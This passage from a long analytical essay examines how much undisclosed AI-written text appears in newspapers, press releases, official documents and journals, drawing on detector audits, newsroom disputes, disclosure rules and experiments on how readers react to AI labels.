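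Critics object that nobody can check a detector's reasoning. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* points out that a plagiarism checker shows the copied source, whereas a detector gives only a verdict. The accused then has to prove that they didn't use AI. In *Pangram is not an oracle*, Emily (2026) raises the related problem of what a detector's accuracy in tests means for its verdict on a single text. She was responding to an accusation that AI had written the winning story for the 2026 Caine Prize for African writing.

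Pangram itself acknowledges that false accusations of AI use can damage reputations and cause emotional trauma. *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative?* (Chakrabarty, 2026) mentions an author who lost a $2 million book deal over AI accusations.

Much of this disagreement goes away if the standard of proof depends on what will happen to the writer. Detector flags are enough for an estimate across thousands of articles, because researchers can allow for the error rate and needn't accuse anyone. Russell and colleagues explicitly refuse to attribute authorship of any single article. One flag on a full-length text is also enough reason for an editor to ask the writer about it privately.

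Rejecting a submission requires more, including a low false positive rate on that kind of text and a chance for the author to reply. Publicly naming or dismissing someone should require evidence that doesn't come from a detector. An outlet that named all 744 flagged writers in the worked example would falsely accuse about 79 of them, even though an 89% chance that each flag is correct would satisfy a court that asks only whether something is more likely than not.

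### Evidence that would settle a dispute

A document's version history is usually the best evidence of who wrote it. Google Docs and similar programs record how a text grew, so an editor can see whether the writer built an argument over several days or pasted 900 finished words at once. This isn't conclusive, because someone can retype a chatbot's answer or paste in a draft they wrote elsewhere. False starts and reordered paragraphs are harder to fake. Notes and interview recordings also help, though they show more about where the ideas came from than about who wrote the sentences.

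A writer's earlier work is a useful comparison if it dates from before November 2022 and is the same kind of writing as the text in question. If a detector also flags the writer's essays from 2015, the writer's style is probably causing false positives. If the detector doesn't flag the earlier work, as with Alpert's article, style is a less likely explanation, though the writer's style may have changed since then.

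The outlet often has its own evidence. The Times presumably has Alpert's submitted draft and a record of its editors' changes. Comparing the two would show whether the flagged sentences were in his draft or were added during editing, but not how he wrote the draft. The Times could also ask him for the draft's version history.

Missing drafts are weaker evidence of AI use than they look, because many honest writers overwrite a single file. Russell and colleagues recommend that reporters keep notes or logs of their AI use while they write. If an outlet asks a contributor to keep drafts before commissioning a piece, it can reasonably draw conclusions when the contributor has none.

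## How much AI-written text is published without a label

Nobody knows how many cases of undisclosed AI text have gone unnoticed, so researchers estimate how common it is by running a detector over a large sample or measuring how often words that AI tends to overuse appear. For news, the main source is Russell and colleagues' audit of American newspapers.

One study collected 186,507 articles from the websites of 1,528 newspapers between 15 June and 15 September 2025. It started with a list of 6,175 newspaper sites and kept those with a working RSS feed, an automatic list of a site's newest articles. About twice a week, it downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each feed. The detector Pangram labelled 5.2% of all the collected articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, a total of 17,059 articles, or about one in 11.

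"Mixed" means that some segments looked human and others looked AI-written. It doesn't show how AI was used: a reporter may have asked a chatbot to rewrite two paragraphs, or may have quoted somebody who used one. The team also tested long quotations separately. Of the articles that contained a long quotation and that Pangram otherwise classified as human, 3.4% had a quotation flagged as AI-written. The reporters may not have known that AI was used in those quotations.

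Three of the eight authors work for Pangram, including Max Spero, whom Business Wire identifies as its co-founder. Pangram sells AI detection, so it benefits from a finding that undisclosed AI is widespread. The team also ran 1,000 of the articles through a competitor, GPTZero. Of the 500 articles Pangram had labeled human, GPTZero also classified 490 as human. Of the 500 Pangram had labeled AI-generated, GPTZero classified 108 as human. The team attributes the disagreement to the detectors' different treatment of mixed text. This explanation seems incomplete, since the team had already counted GPTZero's "mixed" results as AI.

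Detector error probably doesn't change the total much. If a detector flags a share *q* of articles, catches a share *c* of the AI-written ones and has a false positive rate *f*, the true share is (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*c* − *f*). *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* describes other researchers applying this adjustment, the Rogan-Gladen correction, to Pangram's labels. If *q* is 9.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% and a catch rate of 90% give a true share of 10.0%. A false positive rate of 1% and a catch rate of 95% give 8.6%.

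### Which newspapers and which articles

| Articles | Share flagged as AI-generated or mixed |
|---|---|
| Papers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Papers with a circulation below 100,000 | 9.3% |
| Weather | 27.7% |
| Science and technology | 16.1% |
| Health | 11.7% |
| Crime, law and justice | 5.2% |
| Conflict and war | 4.3% |
| Owned by Boone Newsmedia or CherryRoad Media | Over 15% each |
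| Owned by Hearst or Nash Holdings | Under 1% each |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages | 31.0% |

The contrast between large and small newspapers is less clear than the first two rows suggest. Russell and colleagues had circulation figures for only 55% of the articles, mostly print figures from around 2019, and only 24 newspapers had a circulation above 100,000. When they compared newspapers instead of articles, the median AI share was 2.9% for the smaller newspapers and 1.8% for the large ones, and the difference was not significant in one of their two statistical tests. A minority of small newspapers use AI very heavily, while many use little or none.

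Owners also use AI for different kinds of articles. Pangram flagged 81% of the weather reports from Advance Publications, which owns Cleveland.com and discloses its use of AI for weather. At Boone Newsmedia, it flagged articles on many subjects, including 67.7% of those on science and technology. The topic figures are approximate because a language model sorted the articles by topic, and its choices matched those of human reviewers 77% of the time.

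The 31% for other languages is the least certain number in the table. About four-fifths of those flagged articles were in Spanish, and many bilingual outlets presumably translate with software. The team's test suggests that translation isn't the main reason for the high figure, but it covered only one translation model.

### Opinion pieces and individual reporters

Pangram flagged 4.56% of opinion pieces at The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal that summer, 6.4 times the rate for news articles (0.71%). The gap was widest at the Post (5.51% against 0.55%) and much narrower at the Times (2.94% against 1.80%). Pangram classified about 86% of the flagged pieces in both categories as "mixed".

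In the three papers' opinion sections, the share of articles flagged for AI use rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. Most of the writers of flagged articles were occasional contributors, such as politicians, executives and scientists. The rate was below 0.5% among veteran columnists. This difference is unsurprising because guests write their drafts outside the newsroom, often with no editor involved until they submit.

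Some staff reporters use AI far more. The team picked ten reporters with at least three flagged articles each and collected 20,132 of their articles from before and after ChatGPT's release. The flagged share was about zero before the release, 15.7% in 2023 and 40.4% in 2025. Pangram flagged 519 of one reporter's 576 articles in 2025. Because the team chose these reporters for their flagged articles, they aren't representative of reporters in general. But the near-zero share before the release makes it unlikely that Pangram was mistaking their natural style for AI. None of the ten told readers about using AI. The team contacted those with a public email address, and none replied.

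### Labels and factual errors

Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. They also searched the newspapers' websites for AI policies. Twelve newspapers had a policy that allowed AI, two prohibited it and 186 had no public policy. The version that Russell and colleagues published in July 2026 reports a similar result from a smaller check, with disclosures in five of 100 articles.

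If 3.5% of all flagged articles carried a disclosure, roughly 8.8% of the newspaper articles in the audit contained unlabelled AI text. This figure is approximate because taking one article per newspaper gives a tiny weekly the same weight as a chain site that publishes hundreds of labelled weather reports.

The team then reviewed 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written, checking claims against sources such as meeting transcripts. They found at least one false claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and in five of the human-written ones. In a Suncoast News report on a Board of Commissioners meeting, most of the quotations did not appear in the transcript. Another newspaper's article about its own history said the paper printed on five days a week, but it prints on two.

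The difference is too large to be chance, but AI may not account for all of it. The comparison did not match the articles by newspaper or subject, and a newspaper that relies on AI may also have fewer editors. The team counted every false claim as a hallucination, although people make false claims too. One example, that 52% of American women are on Medicaid, reads like a remark by someone the newspaper was quoting. The review also left out mixed articles, so the 41% doesn't apply to them.

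The audit's website, AI News Audit (2025), announced in June 2026 that the team had added articles up to 12 June and rescored everything with a newer version of Pangram. It gave no new overall percentage, so the 9% figure describes the summer of 2025.

### Press releases and official documents

AI text is more common in company press releases than in newspapers. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used word frequencies to analyse 537,413 company press releases. They estimated that by September 2024, AI had written or substantially modified 23.8% of sentences on the distribution service Newswire and 16.5% on PR Newswire, which serves larger companies. For press releases by the United Nations' country teams, the estimate rose from 3.1% in early 2023 to 13.7% in the third quarter of 2024.

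When Liang and colleagues tested their method on known mixtures of human and AI text, it overstated AI's share by two to three percentage points. Subtracting that from their estimates leaves about 21% for Newswire, 13% for PR Newswire and 10 or 11% for the UN. But the method misses AI text that people have edited heavily, so they consider their results a lower bound.

The publisher's announcement, reproduced in Scimex's *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI*, applied the highest of these figures to all corporate press releases and presented a share of sentences as a share of documents. Most companies could use AI for part of their text and still have it write only a quarter of all the sentences.

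Liang and colleagues saw growth level off in 2024 and suggested that AI use might have reached saturation, or that newer models had become harder to detect. More recent data favour the second explanation, or at least show that any pause was temporary. Pangram scanned 178,672 releases on PR Newswire over 12 months and found that the share containing AI text rose from 22% in August 2025 to 48% in June 2026 (Aerts 2026, *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written*).

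Over the whole year, 34% of releases were flagged. Only a quarter of flagged releases were entirely AI-written, and in the median one AI wrote 52% of the text. If the average was close to the median, AI wrote about 18% of all the text, not far above the 2024 estimate. One content-marketing company, HelloNation, issued 2,198 of the 15,205 fully AI-written releases. Aerts wrote the report for Pangram, which has the same commercial interest in it as in the newspaper audit.

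These figures count AI text whether or not the company labelled it. Omitting a label probably misleads readers less in a press release than in a newspaper column, since few people think the executive named in a press release wrote it. But local papers often reprint press releases or quote from them, and a reporter who does so can publish AI text without using AI.

Government documents seem to contain less AI-written text. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) ran Pangram on 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese official sources. The average share of text flagged as AI-written in 2026 was 5% for the American sources and 7% for the Chinese ones, up from almost nothing in 2021. The samples were small, and the American figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 11%. The US Army journal Military Review reached 10%, while White House science office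 releases and the AI-related documents in the Federal Register showed no sign of AI. Pangram partly funded this study too.

Politicians' offices also appear to use AI. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) found a fast-growing share of AI text in English and Swedish parliamentary motions, but no disclosures. It calls this an "egregious violation" of official guidelines, though the guidelines are not binding.

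*The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) counted unspaced em-dashes, which chatbots favour, in press releases from members of the US Congress, rather than using a detector. The frequency of these dashes more than doubled in 2025 after four stable years. It rose in three-quarters of the 262 offices with enough releases to compare, so new members can't explain the whole increase, although new staff might explain some of it.

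Estimates for the web vary widely. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found signs of AI in about one in ten sampled pages, and in about 1% of pages on government and university sites. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, the company Graphite put the share of primarily AI-generated pages at nearly half. Pew and Graphite both took English-language pages from the same public archive, Common Crawl. The detector and the rules for which pages to keep evidently affect the estimates a great deal, so none of these percentages can be assumed to hold for other kinds of text.

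### Estimated use and known cases

By 13 October 2026, Tobitt's tracker of AI scandals in journalism had 33 entries going back to January 2023. Four date from June to September 2025, roughly the period of the newspaper audit, and none is mainly about an American newspaper. Pangram flagged 17,059 American newspaper articles in that time.

The tracker covers only the main cases, and a single entry can involve dozens of articles, so dividing the number of entries by the number of flagged articles wouldn't give a meaningful rate. But even if the public had learned about AI use in 100 of the flagged articles, which is a high estimate, the chance of exposure would have been only 0.6%.

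The audit found cases that would fit the tracker but aren't in it. A newspaper called Argonaut published only AI-generated articles under invented reporters' names, and the syndicated advice column Dear Annie ran answers that Pangram attributed to AI. The researchers weren't trying to expose anyone, and they have replaced the bylines in their published data with aliases.

The 0.6% is a rough upper bound on how often AI use becomes public. The rate for rule-breaking could be higher, because many of the flagged articles may have broken no rule. Since 186 of 200 papers have no public policy on AI, an outsider usually can't tell whether the editors had approved its use. Some flags also come from quotations or reprinted press releases.

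Most of the articles also contained nothing that readers could easily prove wrong. Even among those labelled fully AI-generated, the reviewers found no false claim in 59 of 100. If the 41% error rate holds for all of the roughly 9,800 articles with that label, about 4,000 contain at least one false claim. The tracker lists almost none of these either. Newspapers may have corrected some of the errors without mentioning AI, and others may have gone unnoticed.

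Publication in a prominent newspaper doesn't seem to have made undisclosed AI writing likely to be exposed in 2025. Pangram flagged 267 of the 7,932 opinion pieces that the Times, the Post and the Journal published between January and mid-September. The tracker has no entry about an opinion column at any of the three until Stanley Druckenmiller's, in August 2026.

Journals show a similar gap. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 11.2% of publications in one medical journal, JAMA Network Open, as of March 2025, and that few of those disclosed AI use. Glynn has collected 768 examples of apparently undeclared AI text from the whole academic literature.

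The chance of exposure has probably risen since the audit, at least for well-known writers. Ruberry (2026), in *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram*, describes outsiders who run published articles through Pangram and have revealed AI use at the Times and the Journal. Scanning is also getting cheaper. *Frontier models need only one text* found that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol detects AI prose about as well as Pangram and costs $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 at Pangram's standard price. At those rates, rechecking every article in the 2025 audit would cost about $5,000 instead of $70,000. Most articles that nobody questioned when they appeared are still online, so their authors could be found out years later.

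## Disclosure rules and why authors do not follow them

Most of the newspapers that Russell and colleagues checked had no public AI policy, so reporters who didn't disclose AI use may not have broken any rule. Many academic authors have had rules since 2023, yet they rarely disclose AI use either. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) found two disclosure statements in 100 recent papers from selective journals and conferences, one of which reported no AI use. In a 2024 survey it cites, 81% of 816 researchers had used AI in some way for their research. Some of that use needs no disclosure, but much of it probably does.

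### What different rules require

Ahmetoglu and colleagues reviewed the policies of 11 large academic publishers, including the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The table compares ACM's rule with the Financial Times' *FT Editorial Code of Practice* (2024), two American court rules, a typical consultancy contract and the EU's AI Act.

| Rule | What triggers it | Whom the author or publisher must tell, and where | Who checks |
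|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | Using AI for more than language corrections | Readers, preferably in the acknowledgements | Editors and reviewers, who mostly take the author's word |
| Financial Times | Proposing to use AI to write or create anything for publication | An internal panel and a register beforehand; readers, if the panel approves | The panel, if somebody applies |
| A Texas federal judge's order (2023) | Appearing before that judge | The court, in a signed certificate | The judge and the opposing lawyers |
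| Florida court rule (2026) | Citing legal authorities in a filing, with or without AI | The court, in the filing | The judge and the opposing lawyers |
| Consultancy contract | Whatever the client wrote into it | The client | The client's officials |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Publishing AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Readers, by the time they first see the text | National authorities |

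The Financial Times bans AI writing by default, and contributors must disclose it to get an exception. A contributor who uses AI first and admits it afterwards has still broken the rule.

Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in late May 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. A lawyer who used ChatGPT makes the same statement as one who didn't, so the court doesn't learn whether AI was used. Judge Brantley Starr's order in Texas went further, requiring lawyers to certify either that AI had not drafted their filings or that a person had checked the AI's text against traditional legal sources.

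A consultancy contract requires only the disclosures the client thought to ask for. Australia's employment department had agreed to Deloitte's use of one AI tool to analyse software code, but Deloitte also used other AI tools on the citations. A clause requiring the firm to list every AI tool and what each was used for would have covered both uses, provided the firm knew how its staff were using AI.

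Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an amendment giving some companies more time to comply with a separate duty in the same article, which requires makers of AI systems to mark their output so that software can recognise it. The proposal did not postpone publishers' duty to disclose AI text. Breaking that duty can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

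But the duty exempts AI text that has gone through human review or editorial control, if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Most newspapers would say everything they print meets both conditions. CNET's AI-drafted explainers had human editors, and more than half still needed correcting. Even Brown Brothers Media might claim the exemption, since it now says human editors approve its AI-assisted drafts. Article 50 sets no minimum standard of review, so regulators and courts will have to decide whether a quick read is enough.

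### Four disputes over contributors' use of AI

The exception treats editorial responsibility as a substitute for telling readers. Newspapers disagree about whether it is one, as four disputes from 2026 show.

Ricardo Hausmann used AI to shorten his draft of a Financial Times column on American tariffs. The code clearly covered this use, because it defines generative AI to include tools that summarise or transform existing information. The paper added its note three days after publication, according to Mediaite's *Financial Times Slaps Disclaimer on Harvard Professor’s Anti-Trump Article*. Many people had presumably read the column by then.

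Another publisher might have allowed this. Future, which owns Tom's Guide, bars its editorial teams from generating articles with AI but lets them use it to condense finished human-written text into shorter sections.

On 24 August, less than two weeks after Hausmann's column, The Wall Street Journal published Stanley Druckenmiller's attack on the US Treasury's bond purchases. The next day, in an interview for NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*, he confirmed that he had used AI and said he had rejected many of the AI's suggestions. Nover (2026) reported in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* that the Journal did not disclose the AI use when it published the column and added no note after he confirmed it.

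Paul Gigot, who edits the Journal's opinion pages, applies a stricter rule to his own staff. In a column quoted in *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026), he wrote that they may not let AI draft a column or editorial, because readers need to know that the paper isn't handing its ideas or prose to a machine. He treats outside contributors differently because they aren't professional writers. *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* (LoGiurato, 2026) reports that some of the paper's reporters and their union worried about the precedent.

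Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, made the first public complaint about Jo Tarnawsky's article on the Australian site Crikey, writing on LinkedIn that it would have been ethical to declare that AI wrote much of it. Tarnawsky said she had used ChatGPT for little more than proofreading, but Crikey's ban covered even that, whether or not she declared it. Tobitt reports that the editor-in-chief, Sophie Black, admitted that Crikey hadn't sent Tarnawsky its guidelines before she submitted the piece, and said it should have. Removing the article may have followed the policy, but Tarnawsky can hardly be blamed for not following a rule that nobody had shown her.

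The Sydney Morning Herald and Western Sydney University disagreed about Cath Ellis's use of AI to write an article for the newspaper. The university, where Ellis studies academic integrity, called her use of AI "sophisticated and appropriate" because the model had worked from her own material. The Herald's executive editor, Luke McIlveen, replied that AI "cannot be used to write stories for publication". Nine Publishing (2025), which owns the Herald, gives as a general principle in its AI guidelines that "there must always be a human between any AI tool and our audience". Ellis could reasonably have thought that her article met that principle, since she had supplied the material and submitted the result under her own name, but McIlveen was applying a narrower rule against using AI to do the writing.

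Most American opinion editors seem closer to McIlveen than to Gigot. After the Druckenmiller column, Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab asked editors at 24 prominent newspapers whether they would do the same, and none of those who replied said they would. Abu-Fadel (2026) summarises their answers in *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*. The Los Angeles Times allows outside contributors to use AI for research but not to generate text, and USA Today accepts only basic spelling and grammar checks. The New York Times goes further and bars freelancers from submitting anything "that has been input into these tools", according to the email quoted in Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026). A freelancer therefore may not submit a draft after pasting it into a chatbot to ask whether it makes sense, even without changing a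 word.

Editors have trouble enforcing these rules. Megan Schrader of the Denver Post, which screens letters and columns with a detector, told Benton she was certain the paper had unknowingly published AI-written material. The news site New York Focus used the detector Pangram to check 43 recent opinion pieces by New York politicians, and Pangram flagged most of them as at least partly AI-generated.

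### The reader's right to know and the author's responsibility

The best argument for disclosure is that readers can't find out for themselves how an author produced a text. They judge an essay partly by its apparent effort, and fluent, well-organised prose used to be decent evidence of that. Chris Roberts, who teaches journalism ethics at the University of Alabama, told NOTUS that AI use raises doubts about how much time and thought went into a piece. A publisher that knows AI drafted an essay and doesn't tell readers lets them rely on evidence it knows to be weak. A one-sentence note would fix this, and readers who don't care could ignore it.

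Gigot's side can reply that readers of Druckenmiller's column wanted to know whether the Treasury should intervene in the bond market. His decades of investing, and the damage to his reputation if he was wrong, gave them reason to listen regardless of who chose the words. "My name is on the piece. It's my message," Druckenmiller told NOTUS. Financial readers paid more attention to his criticism of the Treasury secretary than to his style, according to Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026). A note about AI might even mislead readers by suggesting that the opinions came from the software.

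Gigot also compares AI to ghostwriting. Politicians and chief executives have long put their names to columns written by speechwriters or public relations firms, and newspapers rarely tell readers. Kennedy (2026), in *AI commentaries are an abomination*, recalls that Joe Biden had to leave the 1988 presidential race for using the words of Neil Kinnock, a British politician, although nobody minded him using those of his paid speechwriters.

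The comparison with ghostwriting is a good argument against treating AI as uniquely dishonest, but it doesn't show that hiding a ghostwriter is harmless. Newspapers could equally conclude that they should disclose both. Ghostwriters also cost money and take time, which used to limit how many ghostwritten columns editors received.

A more serious problem is that a language model can supply the argument as well as the wording. Gigot's test is whether a column reflects the author's original argument. He was confident that Druckenmiller's did because the Journal had known him for years. An editor can't be as confident about a stranger, so in practice the test favours contributors who are already prominent.

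Helen Jung of The Oregonian accepts part of Gigot's argument. She told Benton that it would be hard to stop ordinary contributors from polishing their writing with AI while the paper runs columns that communications staff wrote or heavily edited. But she wouldn't accept a draft or an argument that AI had generated. This seems a sensible rule for expert opinion. Personal essays and book reviews probably need a stricter one, because readers want the writer's own experience or response, which a model can't have had.

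### How readers react to disclosure

Authors have good reason to expect that disclosing AI use will make people trust them less. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In most of them, participants rated how much they trusted someone after learning about that person's work, and some were also told that the person had disclosed using AI. People who disclosed were consistently trusted less than people who said nothing about AI. Trust fell by about 16% for a professor who disclosed using AI for grading, 18% for a company that disclosed using it in advertising and 20% for a graphic designer.

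Schilke and Reimann tried several ways of softening the disclosure, but none removed the penalty. The penalty appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, which suggests that a mandatory rule would not remove the stigma. Participants who liked technology or thought it accurate still penalised disclosure, though less.

They also found that exposure by a third party reduced trust more than disclosure did. Disclosing AI use therefore preserves more trust than staying silent only if the author would otherwise be caught.

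Studies of news labels have found a smaller but similar effect. In *Or they could just not use it?*, Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon (2024) showed 1,483 Americans AI-generated news articles with or without a label saying so. People who saw the label trusted the news organisation about half a point less on an 11-point scale, but didn't judge the articles less accurate or less fair. Adding a list of each article's sources largely removed the effect. This is encouraging for honest publishers, though the list only helps readers if the sources are real.

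*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested headlines on nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people rate a headline as less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. Participants mostly took the label to mean that AI had written the headline with no human supervision. An author who discloses using AI to tidy up two paragraphs may therefore lose trust because readers assume AI wrote the whole piece unsupervised.

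Disclosure can also affect how people judge a colleague. Ahmetoglu et al. cite research by Reif et al. in which people saw employees who used AI as less competent and less motivated than those who got help from humans.

These experiments mostly measure ratings by strangers, who have no history with the author and nothing at stake. A 20% fall in a trust score doesn't mean a designer would lose 20% of their clients. The experiments also can't show what would happen if nearly everyone disclosed AI use. Readers might stop reacting to the label, or think less of everyone.

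### Why staying silent usually pays

Suppose an author is certain to lose an amount *d* by disclosing AI use, but would lose *e* by staying silent only if exposed, which happens with probability *q*. The average loss from silence is then *qe*, so silence brings the smaller loss on average whenever *qe* is less than *d*.

In the summer of 2025, an American newspaper article with undisclosed AI writing had, on a generous estimate, a 0.6% chance of being exposed. At that rate, an author would be better off disclosing only if exposure did them more than about 167 times as much harm as disclosure. If the chance were 10%, exposure would have to do more than ten times as much harm. This calculation is crude because the risk varies widely. Readers are far more likely to check a billionaire's column for AI writing than a report in a small weekly, and a lawyer who cites an invented case faces an opponent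 who is looking for it.

Exposure sometimes has far worse consequences than a lower trust rating. Ars Technica's reporter lost his job and a New York Times reviewer lost his commissions, though the reporter's article also contained a false quotation and the reviewer's contained another critic's words. Writers whose only fault was non-disclosure have generally been treated more leniently. Hausmann's column stayed online, and Gigot said Druckenmiller would be welcome back. According to To Vima's paraphrase of Gigot's column, Gigot thought Druckenmiller's real offence was admitting that he had used AI.

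A ban on AI gives authors more reason not to disclose that they used it. If Tarnawsky had told Crikey about ChatGPT when she submitted her article, the site would have had to reject it under its own policy. She did not, and the article was published for a day. The Financial Times has a panel that can approve exceptions, but a guest columnist with one article to sell has little reason to apply. Contributors may therefore be least likely to disclose AI use to the outlets that object to it most strongly.

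Some authors who don't disclose AI use haven't weighed the chance of being caught. Ahmetoglu and colleagues discussed disclosure with 11 academics, eight of whom had never written an AI disclosure statement. One professor said it would never cross her mind to declare help with language, then remembered that she had also asked AI for titles. Others wanted a clear threshold for disclosure, or asked how anyone would check that they were telling the truth.

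Even a willing author may not remember enough to disclose accurately. Ahmetoglu and colleagues describe an experiment by Zindulka and others in which people generated ideas and wrote with or without AI. A week later, they often misremembered which ideas and sentences were theirs and which were the AI's. They made the most mistakes when they had mixed their own work with the AI's, which is how many people use a chatbot on a long paper.

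### Structured forms

Gigot doubts that disclosure could work in practice and asks whether editors would have to interrogate every contributor about their chatbot use. A short form could replace much of that questioning. Ahmetoglu and colleagues built one called DAISY, in which researchers report how much AI help they had with six activities, including coding, drafting and language editing. They also report which tools they used and how they checked the output. The software turns the answers into a statement that the author can edit. The form takes an estimated five to ten minutes to fill in.

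They tested it on 31 academics, each of whom chose a paper they had helped to write. The participants first wrote a disclosure statement on their own and then used the form. The lead researcher scored each statement on six elements that publishers commonly ask for:

| Element | Written alone | Generated by DAISY |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the tool | 48% | 81% |
| Version of the tool | 19% | 42% |
| Where in the paper the authors used AI | 16% | 81% |
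| Purpose | 77% | 84% |
| Extent of use | 13% | 74% |
| Authors' responsibility for the content | 16% | 81% |
| Average number of elements, out of six | 1.90 | 4.42 |

Ahmetoglu and colleagues acknowledge that much of this improvement was inevitable, because the form includes questions about most of the things they scored. Every participant also used the form second, so some of the gain could have come from thinking about the same paper twice.

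One participant's two disclosure statements are better evidence that the form helps. Without the form, this author reported using ChatGPT for grammar and declared that the authors had written all the content. After using the form, the author disclosed that AI had also drafted or rewritten text in a few places and generated or revised several figures or tables. The first statement would have misled readers, perhaps without the author meaning to.

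Participants didn't become less comfortable with disclosure. They rated how comfortable they would be using each statement in a real manuscript on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 6.68 for the statement they wrote alone and 8.00 for the edited DAISY version, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nearly half of the 31 participants preferred the edited version, and nine preferred their own. None of them was submitting the statement to an editor who could reject the paper, so the study can't show whether they would be as open if they were.

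A form can remind forgetful authors and help confused ones, but it can't make anyone tell the truth. Several participants said they would rather have their usual chatbot write the disclosure. The chatbot doesn't have the paper's full history, so it could easily produce a polished statement that leaves out most of the AI use.

### Graded labels

Since readers tend to assume that "AI-generated" means fully automated, a more specific label should mislead them less. The Financial Times already labels its AI features more prominently when no person checks the output, and less prominently when a journalist has edited it, according to *Tricky Trade-Offs on a Transparency Spectrum* (Lohn and Simon, 2025). The study draws on internal documents and interviews with 12 of the newspaper's managers. Lohn was the newspaper's product director for AI at the time, which gave the study unusual access but little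 distance from its subject.

Grading labels by human oversight makes sense because oversight affects how likely an error is to reach readers. But Lohn and Simon list nine factors that influence what the paper discloses, including commercial sensitivities and space on the page. Readers who see a small label, or none, can't tell which of these factors was decisive.

The Media Copilot, a site about AI in journalism, uses a more informative label. It credited its article about the opinion editors to its AI writer, The Copilot, listed Abu-Fadel as the editor, and explained in a note below that AI had drafted the text and editors had revised it. Readers can see who did what, but not how thoroughly anyone checked the facts.

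An outlet can accurately label how much AI was used when it runs the tools itself, but with outside contributors it has to rely on what they admit. A label such as "AI condensed the author's draft" would have described Hausmann's column well, but it could have appeared only if he had told the Financial Times before publication and the paper had been willing to print it.

### Signed certification

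A signed statement makes the author choose between telling the truth and lying to a particular person. An author who skips an optional disclosure can later say they didn't know about it, but that excuse is much weaker if they signed a false certificate. Crikey would have avoided much of its dispute if it had asked Tarnawsky to sign its guidelines before she wrote anything.

The content of a certification matters more than the signature on it. Florida's rule has lawyers confirm that their citations are real, which they can do honestly whether or not they used AI, so they need not fear a penalty for disclosing AI use. Journals and government agencies could similarly require authors to confirm that they have opened every source they cite. This would probably prevent more invented references than requiring them to disclose AI use. Deloitte's report for Western Australia disclosed its use of AI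 and still contained invented references.

Certification won't stop everyone, since the lawyers who filed invented cases had already certified their briefs by signing them under Rule 11. Certifying sources also doesn't show readers who wrote the text. An outlet that cares about authorship has to ask about it separately, ideally in private and before it commissions the piece. Contributors will answer more honestly if they know they won't automatically lose the commission for admitting some AI use.

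## Whether rules, detection and penalties reduce undisclosed use

In the simplest model of deterrence, a person breaks a rule if the benefit exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of exposure. Detection raises the chance of exposure and sanctions raise the penalty. A rule that nobody enforces raises neither, though some people will follow it because they want to be honest.

The model fits a columnist who knowingly breaks an editor's ban on AI. The generous estimate of the chance of exposure for American newspaper articles in 2025 is 0.6%. At that rate, even a heavy penalty gives the columnist little reason to stop.

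A penalty cannot deter a lawyer from citing a fake case that they believe is real, but only give them a reason to check that the case exists. Suppose checking a brief takes an hour worth $300, and the penalty for an invented case is $3,000, the median payment in US cases involving lawyers. Checking then saves money on average if skipping it would bring more than a 10% chance of a penalty.

The chance of being caught depends on how likely the draft is to contain a fake case and how likely someone is to find it. If a lawyer thinks that one AI draft in five contains a fake case and that half of those are discovered, the chance is 10% and checking is barely worthwhile. A lawyer who believes AI no longer invents cases will skip the check however large the fine.

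Not knowing how AI works was once a plausible excuse. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that judges became more willing to impose large penalties as more people learned how it works. People also seem to check more when they expect somebody to notice mistakes. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) cites a March 2026 paper which found that service workers who didn't validate AI-generated content failed to do so mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

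### Disclosure rules at 5,114 journals

The largest test of written rules is *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), which compared AI use in journals with and without an AI policy. It covered 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers they published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70% of the journals had a policy, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure.

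The study estimated AI use in each group of papers by counting the adjectives in the abstracts and calculating which mixture of human and AI writing would best explain the counts. The estimated AI share rose steeply from 2023 in both groups, and its monthly growth did not differ significantly between them. Two other ways of counting words gave closely matching trends, as did a check on full texts.

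This is good evidence that the policies didn't noticeably slow the spread of AI writing, but few of them were meant to. Of the journals that allow AI, 96.8% permit it for writing and editing. Everyone could follow a disclosure rule without using AI any less, so the number of disclosures is a better test of whether the rule works.

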